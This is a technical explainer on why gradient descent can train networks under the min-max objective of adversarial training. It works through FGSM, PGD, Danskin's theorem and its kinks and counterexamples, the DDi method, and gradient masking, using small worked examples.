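# Gradient Descent on the Non-Convex Min-Max Problem of Adversarial Training

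## What adversarial training asks gradient descent to do

Adversarial training teaches neural networks to withstand small changes to their inputs that are chosen to make them fail. For each training image, the procedure searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered image rather than on the original, as ordinary training would. The search is itself an optimisation problem, nested inside the larger problem of fitting the network. People often say that gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, cannot solve this nested problem directly because the problem is non-convex. Whether that is right depends on what gradient descent needs at each step and which of those requirements the nested problem fails to meet.

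### Ordinary training

A neural network turns an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) into a score for each possible label. How it does so depends on its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on the input x when the correct label is y: the loss is near zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

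$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Gradient descent starts from some θ and computes the gradient ∇θL, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It then moves every parameter a little way against its slope, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the gradient noisy but much faster to compute. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers of the network with the chain rule. If it continues past the first layer, it also yields the gradient that attackers use, ∇ₓL, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel.

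A convex function is bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global one. (For maximisation, the corresponding shape is concave.) The loss of a neural network is non-convex in θ, so it lacks this guarantee. According to Sharan (2025), in *Trustworthy ML*, gradient methods then converge to a stationary point, where no direction gives a first-order improvement. This point may be a mediocre local minimum or a saddle point. Cevher (2021), in *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial ML*, lists non-convexity among the barriers to training any neural network, and says that practitioners usually rely on the noise in stochastic gradients and on momentum (carrying over part of the previous steps) to deal with it.

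### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added an imperceptibly small pattern to a photograph, which changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it. Inputs of this kind are called adversarial examples. Random noise rarely has the same effect, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*.

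Robustness can only be defined relative to a perturbation set Δ, which contains the changes δ that the attacker may add to an input. The usual choice allows each pixel to change by at most ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Other choices limit the Euclidean length of δ, or allow small rotations and shifts of the image.

Adversarial training then replaces the loss on each example by the largest loss that the attacker can cause:

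$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) divides this min-max objective into an inner maximisation, which searches for the worst change δ to one input while the parameters θ are fixed, and an outer minimisation, which adjusts θ. A change that attains the largest loss is called a maximiser. Once the attacker has chosen a maximiser, the value of the inner maximisation depends only on θ, so it can be written as a function φ(θ), the worst-case loss.

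The order of "min" and "max" matters because the attacker chooses δ after the network's weights are fixed and can tailor it to them. If the largest loss over the perturbation set is small for a given input, no allowed change to that input fools the network, including changes that nobody has tried.

Training on random changes instead of the worst one in the box would leave an ordinary average to minimise, but it gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. A network trained with random noise of size ε in each pixel misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

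Given θ and an input x+δ, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss at that input with respect to the parameters or the pixels. It doesn't determine whether another input in the box has a higher loss, so it doesn't find the point where the loss is highest. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the box around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and a gradient at the centre describes the loss only near the centre.

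### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier none of this is a problem. Let the score be w·x, the weighted sum of the pixels, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). Adding δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), a sum to which every pixel contributes separately. The attacker can therefore treat each pixel on its own and push it by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε‖w‖₁ for short, and the inner maximisation has a closed form:

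$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L = \log\!\left(1+\exp\!\left(-y\,(w\cdot x)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\right)\right)$$

In a two-pixel example with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1 and the loss is 0.313. The worst allowed change, δ = (−0.1, +0.1), moves the input to (0.9, 1.1), which reduces the margin to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.403.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, finds this change without the formula. It computes the input gradient by backpropagation, keeps only the signs, and multiplies them by ε. Here the input gradient is about (−0.54, +0.27), so the signs are (−, +) and the change is again (−0.1, +0.1). The method is always exact for logistic regression. It does more damage when the input has many pixels, because ε‖w‖₁ grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel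 stays small. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish threes from sevens on MNIST had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

The outer minimisation is equally easy, because the closed form is convex in w. One could train on it directly and never run an attack. One could also perturb the input, treat the perturbation as a constant, and backpropagate as usual. At the perturbed input (0.9, 1.1), this gives the gradient (−0.299, −0.365) with respect to w, and differentiating the closed form gives the same result. One descent step of size 1 takes w to about (2.30, −0.64) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.403 to 0.226.

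### What a hidden layer changes

Adding a layer of hidden units between the pixels and the score makes the attacker's choices interdependent. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and applies a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. A change to one pixel may now raise one unit's output and lower another's, and whether a unit responds depends on the values of the other pixels, so the attacker can no longer choose the change to each pixel separately.

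Adding up the worst case for each part doesn't work either. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point about penalties on the size of the weights. With several output classes, a single change to the input usually can't align with all the weight vectors at once, so such a penalty overestimates the damage the change can do. In a deep network, it overestimates the damage even more.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Let its score be 3 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(1 − 2x), let the data point be x = 1 with label +1, and let the attacker move x by up to 1, so that x can range from 0 to 2.

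| Input x | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| 1 (the data point) | 2 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.313 |

At the data point, the loss increases to the right, so FGSM moves to x = 2, where the loss is 0.313. This is only a local maximum. The true worst case is x = 0, at the other end of the allowed range and across a dip in the loss. Training on x = 2 also doesn't correct the second hidden unit, which causes the high loss at x = 0. That unit outputs zero at x = 2, so backpropagation gives all its weights zero gradient.

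Larger networks are also piecewise linear, with many more pieces. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the score is a linear function of the input, and the worst change within that region is easy to compute. But k hidden units allow up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. Sharan writes the exact problem for a single hidden layer as a combinatorial one and notes that off-the-shelf solvers do not scale beyond a few hundred hidden units. The general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The method that works for any linear classifier therefore doesn't extend to networks with a hidden layer in general, but some special cases can be solved exactly. *Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* derives solutions for a range of models, including two-layer networks, under particular losses and limits on the change. Some of these solutions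 are closed forms, and others are small, tractable optimisation problems.

### Linearising the search

FGSM carries the linear recipe over to deep networks by pretending that they are linear near the data point. With g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) for the input gradient, it approximates the loss by its tangent plane:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta$$

Over the box, the right-hand side is largest at

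$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Two papers from November 2015 used this approximation in an explicit min-max objective for neural networks. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) wrote that the inner problem "can still be difficult to solve in general" and used a linear approximation of the network's output. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) called finding the exact maximiser intractable in general. They added that even running an approximate optimisation to the end for every parameter update would take too much computation. Their algorithm takes one ascent step on the input and then one descent step on the parameters, and they expected training to take twice as long as usual.

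Both papers worked out the linearised attack for different perturbation sets. The answer depends on how one measures the size of a change, as the two-pixel classifier from above shows (all three rows use ε = 0.1, and for a linear classifier all three are exact):

| Limit on the change | Linearised worst change | In the example | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by at most ε (ℓ∞) | ε in every pixel, with the sign of g | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.700 | 0.403 |
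| Euclidean length at most ε (ℓ2) | length ε in the direction of g | (−0.089, +0.045) | 0.776 | 0.378 |
| Sum of absolute changes at most ε (ℓ1) | all of ε on the pixel with the steepest slope | (−0.1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.371 |

The error from linearising the loss depends on ε, because a tangent plane approximates the loss well only nearby. Mądry and colleagues give the example of Shaham and colleagues, who tested their networks only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the labels. The 70% therefore reflects the weakness of the attack and cannot be the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest allowed attack.

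### Taking several steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way. It starts at a point δ⁰ in the perturbation set, often a random one, and repeats

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\!\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and clipping moves any pixel that has left the box back to the box's edge. The method climbs the loss L, but it can be called "descent" because climbing L is the same as descending −L. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

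Unlike FGSM, PGD can follow a curved loss surface, but it is still a local search. In the one-input network above, PGD from the data point climbs to x = 2, just as FGSM does. From a random start, small steps reach the true worst case only if the start lies below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Ten independent starts would all miss it about 6% of the time. The loss found by any such attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

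### The training loop

The standard procedure combines either attack with ordinary SGD:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Attack the batch. With θ fixed, run FGSM or PGD on each example and keep the change δᵢ that it returns.
3. Hold each δᵢ fixed, as if the perturbed images had been in the data set all along. Compute the loss on them and backpropagate to θ.
4. Move θ a small step against the average gradient. Discard the changes δᵢ and go back to step 1.

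Adversarial training requires only a small change to ordinary training code. In the working code from the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the adversarial training function differs from the normal one by little more than a call to the attack. The chapter trains a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.1. After ten passes over the data, the error rate under a 20-step PGD attack is 71% with normal training and 2.8% with adversarial training. Doubling the number of attack steps at test time raises the second figure only to 2.9%. This is weak evidence about the true worst case, because MNIST is an easy data set and PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. The results do show that SGD with backpropagation can run on the problem and make some progress.

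Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a 7-step attack takes about eight times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, and training with a 40-step attack takes about forty-one times as much.

Holding δᵢ fixed in step 3 is questionable because the worst change depends on θ. After the update, the attacker would choose differently, and the gradient ignores this. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the problem in 2014. The sign function in FGSM has a derivative that is zero or undefined everywhere, so descent through it cannot account for how the attack changes with the parameters. They tried differentiable attacks, such as adding the scaled gradient without taking signs, and got a much weaker regularising effect, possibly because those attacks were easier to resist. For exact maximisers, Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which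 the attack's dependence on θ can be ignored when computing the gradient.

### Four claims in one

"SGD with backpropagation cannot be applied directly because the problem is non-convex" runs together at least four different statements:

- The outer minimisation is non-convex, so descent on θ may end in a poor stationary point.
- The inner maximisation is non-concave, so the attack may miss the maximum.
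- The quantity to minimise is itself a maximum, and training needs its derivative.
- Two optimisations with opposed aims are coupled, and each one changes the problem that the other has to solve.

Non-convexity in θ cannot fully explain why adversarial training is hard, because training an ordinary neural network is non-convex too. In *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain why people still trust gradient descent for ordinary training. On a smooth non-convex function, gradient descent with a suitable step size lowers the objective at each step, and under mild assumptions it provably approaches a stationary point. These two properties don't guarantee a global minimum, but they are enough to expect a reasonable result. Anyone who thinks adversarial training is different has to show that it loses one of these properties.

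The non-concave inner problem is a better candidate. Ordinary training has no such problem, because the input is given and the gradient belongs to the right objective, even if that objective is non-convex. In adversarial training, a failed search means that the update uses the wrong input, as with the hidden unit that received no gradient. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, notes beside the training loop that one cannot solve the inner problem to optimality. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) uses adversarial training as an example of its problem class and calls a non-concave inner maximisation "inherently challenging". This difficulty is a reason to distrust the value the search returns, but one has to measure how far that value falls short on real networks.

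Even if an attacker with unlimited computing power always found a maximiser, the gradient of the loss at that point might not equal the gradient of φ. Huang and colleagues saw that SGD needs the gradient of φ and offered a proposition that evaluates the gradient of the loss at the exact maximiser and holds almost everywhere.

Razaviyayn and colleagues report that general non-convex min-max problems have no widely accepted method comparable to gradient descent. The obvious candidate takes a descent step for one player and an ascent step for the other, either in turn or simultaneously. The coupling between the players can make this method fail even on very simple functions. For example, if x descends and y ascends simultaneously on f(x, y) = xy with step size α, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution at (0, 0) by 1 + α², so the players spiral outwards forever.

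Adversarial training is a milder case than this. Each training example has its own δ, which the loop searches for afresh at every update, so δ doesn't lag behind the parameters as y lags behind x in the spiral. If the search always succeeded, the coupling would disappear and each update would be a step on the single function φ, provided that the gradient at the maximiser gives a descent direction for φ.

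## Theorems on the gradient of a worst-case loss

The training loop treats the attacker's best change δ as fixed when it computes the gradient, even though δ depends on the parameters θ. The loop is still gradient descent on the worst-case loss φ if the gradient at the attacked input equals the gradient of φ, and a small enough step still lowers φ if that gradient gives a descent direction. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which this holds.

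### Danskin's theorem

For a single training example, write F(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x+δ, y), so that φ(θ) is the largest value of F(θ, δ) over the perturbation set Δ. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, the theorem has these conditions:

- Δ is non-empty and compact, which for a set of pixel changes means closed and bounded. The box ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε qualifies.
- For every δ in Δ, F is differentiable in θ.
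- The gradient ∇θF(θ, δ) is continuous in θ and δ together.

Let Δ*(θ) be the set of all maximisers at θ. The theorem gives the slope of φ in any direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta F(\theta,\delta)$$

If there is only one maximiser δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇θF(θ, δ*), which is what the training loop computes.

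The conditions don't require F to be convex in θ or concave in δ, so the gradient is still correct in the non-convex problem, although δ* is hard to find.

The chain rule shows where the attacker's reaction goes. Suppose the maximiser is unique and moves smoothly with θ. Then φ(θ) = F(θ, δ*(θ)), and

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta F(\theta,\delta^*)+\left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta F(\theta,\delta^*)$$

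The second term is the effect of the attacker's movement. For the box, it is zero because each pixel contributes the product of the loss's slope in that pixel and the pixel's movement, and one of these is zero. If a pixel's change lies strictly between −ε and ε, the slope is zero, since otherwise the attacker could increase the loss by moving the pixel. If the change is at ±ε and the loss still increases outwards, a tiny change in θ leaves the pixel where it is.

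Let F(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −2 and 2. For θ near 1, the maximiser is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, which has slope 1 at θ = 1. Differentiating F with respect to θ while holding δ fixed at 1 also gives 1, even though the maximiser changes with θ.

Another argument doesn't require differentiating the maximiser. If δ* is a maximiser at θ, then φ(θ′) ≥ F(θ′, δ*) for every θ′, because the attacker can always keep δ*. The two sides are equal at θ′ = θ, so the gap between them is smallest there, and if both functions have gradients at θ, the gradients agree. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends a 2002 theorem of this kind by Milgrom and Segal from one parameter to many. The paper also notes that Danskin's assumptions don't guarantee that φ has a gradient, so his theorem in general gives only directional derivatives.

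The inequality also shows the weakness of the training loop. Each descent step holds δ* fixed and lowers F(·, δ*), which is a lower bound on φ. Whether φ also falls depends on how the step changes the loss at the other perturbations in Δ.

### Several maximisers

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem. Their Corollary A.2 takes any maximiser δ̄, unique or not, and holds that −∇θF(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ as long as it isn't zero. The proof sets h = ∇θF(θ, δ̄) and applies Danskin's formula. The maximum over all maximisers is at least the value at δ̄, so

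$$\varphi'(\theta;h)\;\ge\; h\cdot h=\|h\|^2>0$$

This proves that φ rises along +h. The corollary requires φ to fall along −h. That would follow if φ were differentiable, because reversing the direction reverses the sign of the slope. But φ is a maximum, so it can have kinks, and it can rise in both directions from a kink.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, refuted the corollary with a counterexample in which the gradient at an exact maximiser increases the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Cevher (2023), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, marks the corollary "proven wrong!" and gives a one-parameter case: the maximum of θδ over δ in [−1, 1] is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and choosing δ = 1 suggests a step to the left, which raises |θ|. One could shrug this off, since θ = 0 is already the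 minimum and no direction leads down. With a second parameter that excuse disappears. Let

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\left(\theta_1+2\delta\theta_2\right)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$$

At the origin all δ tie again. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2). A step of length t against it leads to (−t, −2t), where φ = −t + 4t = 3t, so φ rises for every t > 0. (Here and below, a step "of length t" means t times the vector.) A step of length t along (−1, 0) lowers φ by t. Danskin's formula gives slopes of 5 along (1, 2) and 3 along (−1, −2), so φ rises both in the direction given by the corollary and in the opposite direction. The gradient at any other maximiser δ is (1, 2δ), and stepping against it lowers φ only if |δ| < ¼.

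Under Danskin's conditions, φ is differentiable at almost every θ, and wherever it is differentiable, all the maximisers have the same gradient. The corollary's conclusion is therefore correct at almost every θ, which fits the "almost everywhere" in the proposition by Huang and colleagues. But a training step has a finite length, so it can still raise φ near a tie between maximisers. At θ = (0, 0.01), the maximiser is unique and its gradient (1, 2) points uphill, but a descent step with step size above about 0.013 overshoots the kink and raises φ.

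Near ties may also be common. In Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game*, attacks on the same image from different starting points end at well-separated perturbations with similar losses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) gives a geometric reason. If the loss only counts errors, every misclassified point in the perturbation set is a maximiser, and there are infinitely many of them on many images because researchers usually set ε well above the smallest perturbation that fools the network. This argument is only suggestive, since training uses the smoother cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes), which may have a different set of maximisers. Minimisation also pushes towards ties, because lowering the worst attack's loss eventually makes some other attack equally bad.

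The two-parameter example also suggests why training might work even though some steps raise φ. Suppose gradient descent starts at the origin with step size 0.1 and chooses δ = 1 whenever there is a tie. The first step goes to (−0.1, −0.2) and raises φ to 0.3. Now δ = −1 is the only maximiser, with gradient (1, −2), so the second step goes to (−0.2, 0), where φ = −0.2. Over four steps, the values of φ are 0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4. Steps of 0.1 along (−1, 0) would instead give 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4. Both paths reach φ = −0.4 after four steps, although gradient descent raises φ on every other step.

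This example is convex in θ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of the theorem: if F is convex in θ for every δ, the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of φ, meaning the slope of a plane that touches φ and never lies above it. A small step against a subgradient may raise φ, but it moves θ closer to every point where φ is lower. In the example, the first step raises φ but cuts the distance to (−1, 0) from 1 to about 0.92. This guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks because their loss isn't convex in θ.

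### Mixing several attacks

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a repair, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It looks for a direction that lowers the loss at all the maximisers at once. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, write the method out as follows:

1. Run M attacks on each input in the batch, for instance PGD from M different starting points.
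2. For each attack m, compute the gradient vₘ of the average loss over the batch with respect to θ.
3. Find non-negative weights α₁, …, α_M that sum to 1 and make the mixture v = α₁v₁ + … + α_Mv_M as short as possible.
4. Divide v by its length and take a step against it.

The mixtures form a convex set, so the shortest one, v, satisfies v·vₘ ≥ ‖v‖² for every m. Moving against v therefore lowers each of the M losses at a rate of at least ‖v‖² per unit of t, which is why the shortest mixture is the right choice. If v is zero, no direction lowers all of the losses to first order, and θ is a stationary point with respect to those attacks.

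For the two-parameter example, the attacks δ = 1 and δ = −1 give the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their shortest mixture, half of each, is (1, 0), so DDi steps along (−1, 0), as it should. If the attacks had instead found δ = 1 and δ = ½, the gradients would be (1, 2) and (1, 1), the shortest mixture would be (1, 1), and a step of t against it would raise φ by t. So DDi needs a sample of maximisers that covers the relevant gradients. It also takes about M times as much computation as PGD training, since each attack needs its own steps and backward pass to θ.

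On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, robustness rose more steeply with DDi than with PGD early in training, and training was more stable. Batch normalisation is a common technique that rescales each hidden unit's values by their mean and spread over the batch. On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, the kind most people train, PGD still did better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain this. Part of the difficulty is that the theorem covers neither component. ReLUs break its smoothness condition. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the changes to the other images in the batch, so attacking each image separately no longer gives the worst case for the batch. Cevher, one of the paper's authors, concludes in the lecture slides that the lack of descent doesn't seem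 to matter in practice.

Raina and colleagues found a further problem when they tried DDi on text. They trained DeBERTa, a language model used as a classifier, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and attacked it with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. They traced an apparent tripling of accuracy under attack to step 4 of DDi, the division by the length of the gradient, which made the classifier almost 100% confident in every answer. An attacker who chooses word swaps by how much they change the confidence then sees almost no change. This is a form of gradient masking, where attacks fail although harmful changes exist. To undo it, the attacker divides the model's output scores by a constant that makes its confidence realistic again, searches for harmful texts on the rescaled model, and uses them on the original.

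| Training method | Accuracy under TextFooler | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | – |
| PGD | 19.9% | – |
| Ordinary, gradients normalised | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD, gradients normalised | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The classifier in the third row never saw an adversarial example in training, yet normalisation alone gave it most of the apparent gain. These DDi runs used three attacks of three steps each. With five steps, and after rescaling, DDi kept 31.1% accuracy against a different word-swapping attack, compared with 25.2% for normalised PGD. This may be a real benefit, but the DDi figure varied by 4.6 points between runs, which is most of the 5.9-point difference. DDi also normalises its gradients on images, so this check is worth repeating on the CIFAR-10 comparison.

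### A maximiser that is only local

When there are several exact maximisers, the gradient at one of them can fail to give a descent direction for φ, but the attack still attains φ. PGD may stop at a lower local maximum, where the gradient can be wrong even if φ is smooth.

Suppose the loss has two peaks over the perturbation set, with heights 1 + θ and 2 − θ, where θ is a single parameter. At θ = 0 the worst-case loss φ is 2. If the attack finds the lower peak, the gradient is +1, and a step of size 0.1 moves θ to −0.1. The lower peak drops from 1 to 0.9, but the higher one grows, so φ rises from 2 to 2.1. If the attack keeps finding the lower peak, ten steps reduce the logged training loss from 1 to 0 while φ rises from 2 to 3. If the attack had found the higher peak instead, the step would have moved θ towards 0.5, where φ reaches its minimum and both peaks have height 1.5.

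Mądry and colleagues anticipated this objection and responded by shrinking the perturbation set to a region Δ′ in which the local maximum is the global one. Danskin's theorem applied to Δ′ shows that the step reduces the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to Δ′. They add that if the attack found a genuine adversarial example, the step lowers the loss on that example and so makes progress. Both statements are true of the lower peak above, but they don't concern φ, since the real attacker isn't confined to Δ′. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) is more cautious. It cites Danskin's theorem as the reason for adversarial training, then concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" because the attack doesn't solve the inner problem exactly, and relies instead on the good empirical results.

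An attack can come close to the maximum value and still give a gradient that points in the wrong direction. If the heights are changed to 1.99 + θ and 2 − θ, the lower peak at θ = 0 is within 0.01 of the maximum, but its gradient still has the wrong sign, so a step of 0.1 again raises φ to 2.1. The damage is limited, though, if the attack always comes within 0.01 of the maximum. At θ = −0.1 the peaks have heights 1.89 and 2.1, so such an attack must find the higher one. The next step returns to θ = 0, and φ never exceeds 2.1. A lot therefore depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum on real networks, and on whether convergence proofs can allow for a small gap.

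A failed search can also stop training altogether. Liang and colleagues give an example with one data point at 0 with target value 0, a single ReLU and a squared loss:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le\delta\le 1}\;\max(\theta\delta,\,0)^2$$

At θ = 1 the maximiser is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. A descent step of size 0.1 would lower φ from 1 to 0.64. But δ = 0 is a stationary point of the attacker's problem, and the gradient with respect to θ is zero there, so an update based on it doesn't change θ. PGD started at the data point stays at δ = 0 because the loss is flat there. Half of all random starts also get stuck, because the ReLU outputs zero for every negative δ.

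### Activations with kinks

Danskin's theorem requires F to be differentiable in θ, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is harmless in practice because the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training will never land on one. This is sensible for ordinary training, where nothing steers the data towards the kinks, but an attacker who maximises the loss may well steer the data towards them.

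In a region of input space where no ReLU switches on or off, the scores are linear in the input, so the cross-entropy is convex. A convex function on a flat-sided region attains its maximum at a corner, and the corners here lie where the walls of the box meet each other or the surfaces on which a hidden unit's input is zero. So if the maximiser is unique, either every pixel is at a wall of the box or at least one hidden unit has an input of exactly zero.

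At such a maximiser, holding δ fixed can give the wrong gradient even if the attack is almost perfect. Let

$$F(\theta,\delta)=\theta-3\,|\delta-\theta|,\qquad \delta\in[-1,1]$$

A network can compute this with two ReLUs, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). For any θ between −1 and 1, the maximiser is δ = θ, at the kink, and φ(θ) = θ with slope 1. An attack that stops just above the kink gives a gradient of 4, and one that stops just below gives −2. The negative gradient has the wrong sign, so a gradient descent step from θ = 0 with step size 0.1 raises φ from 0 to 0.2. These errors occur at every θ between −1 and 1, however close the attack gets to the kink, so the measure-zero argument doesn't help. The movement term in the chain rule no longer vanishes, because the loss isn't flat on either side of its peak. The term is +3 just below the kink, which corrects −2 to 1, and −3 just above it,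 which corrects 4 to 1. If attacks stopped above and below the kink equally often, the average gradient would also be 1, so random starts might cancel some of the error.

Is there a version of the theorem that allows kinks? Liang and colleagues give one, based on a generalised derivative due to the mathematician Frank Clarke. Where a function f has a kink, Clarke's directional derivative f°(z; d) is the steepest slope in direction d that one can find arbitrarily close to z. The Clarke subdifferential ∂f(z) is the set of vectors v with v·d ≤ f°(z; d) in every direction d. For a smooth function it contains only the gradient, and for a ReLU at zero it contains every slope from 0 to 1. The generalised theorem reads

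$$\partial\varphi(\theta)=\mathrm{conv}\left\{\partial_\theta F(\theta,\delta):\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)\right\}$$

where conv means all mixtures with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Besides a compact Δ and some continuity conditions, it requires that F change with θ at a bounded rate that holds for all δ, and that F be Clarke regular in θ, which means that its ordinary one-sided slopes equal Clarke's.

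Regularity is restrictive because it allows upward kinks such as |u| but excludes downward kinks such as −|u|. Moving away from zero in either direction, −|u| has an ordinary slope of −1, while its Clarke slope is +1. The example above has this kind of kink, and there the right-hand side of the formula contains every number from −2 to 4, although φ has the single slope 1. ReLU networks generally contain both kinds of kink, because output weights can be positive or negative. Even where the theorem applies, it needs at least one exact maximiser, as the single-ReLU example in the same appendix shows. An element of the subdifferential also isn't necessarily a descent direction, for the same reason as with several maximisers.

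### Differentiating through the attack

If the movement term doesn't vanish, one can try to compute it instead of dropping it. An attack computes a change δ from θ, so the loss at that δ is a function of θ alone and has a gradient with respect to θ.

Unrolling treats the steps of the attack as extra layers of the network. Take PGD without the sign function, so that each step adds α∇ₓL to δ and clips the result. Let D_t be the matrix of derivatives of δᵗ with respect to θ, with D₀ = 0 because the starting point doesn't depend on θ. Differentiating one step gives

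$$D_{t+1}=C_t\left[D_t+\alpha\left(\nabla^2_{xx}L\;D_t+\nabla^2_{x\theta}L\right)\right]$$

where C_t sets the rows of all clipped pixels to zero. After K steps, the full gradient is ∇θL + D_Kᵀ∇ₓL. Backpropagation can compute this without ever forming the matrices D_t, but it has to keep all K steps in memory and differentiate through gradients, which requires second derivatives.

The implicit method skips the steps and uses only the condition that the end point should satisfy. At a smooth maximum inside the box, ∇δF(θ, δ*) = 0. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

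$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}F\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}F$$

At the exact maximum neither method changes anything, because both multiply this movement by a zero slope. They differ when the attack stops early. For F(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 at θ = 1, ascent steps of size ½ from δ = 0 give:

| Estimate of the slope of φ (true value 1) | After one step (δ = 0.5) | After three steps (δ = 0.875) |
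|---|---|---|
| δ held fixed | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Unrolled | 0.75 | 0.984 |
| Implicit formula at the point reached | 1 | 1 |

Unrolling squares the error here, reducing it from ½ to ¼ and from ⅛ to 1/64. The implicit formula is exact only because F is quadratic in δ.

Neither method transfers easily to the attacks that people train with. PGD usually uses the sign function, as FGSM does, and its derivative is zero wherever it is defined. At almost every θ, unrolling therefore returns the same gradient as holding δ fixed, and it misses the jumps that occur when a sign flips. The implicit formula is hard to apply to ReLU networks because their loss is convex in the input between kinks, so no region has a smooth, strictly curved maximum in its interior. The matrix to invert is also usually singular, because its rank is less than the number of classes.

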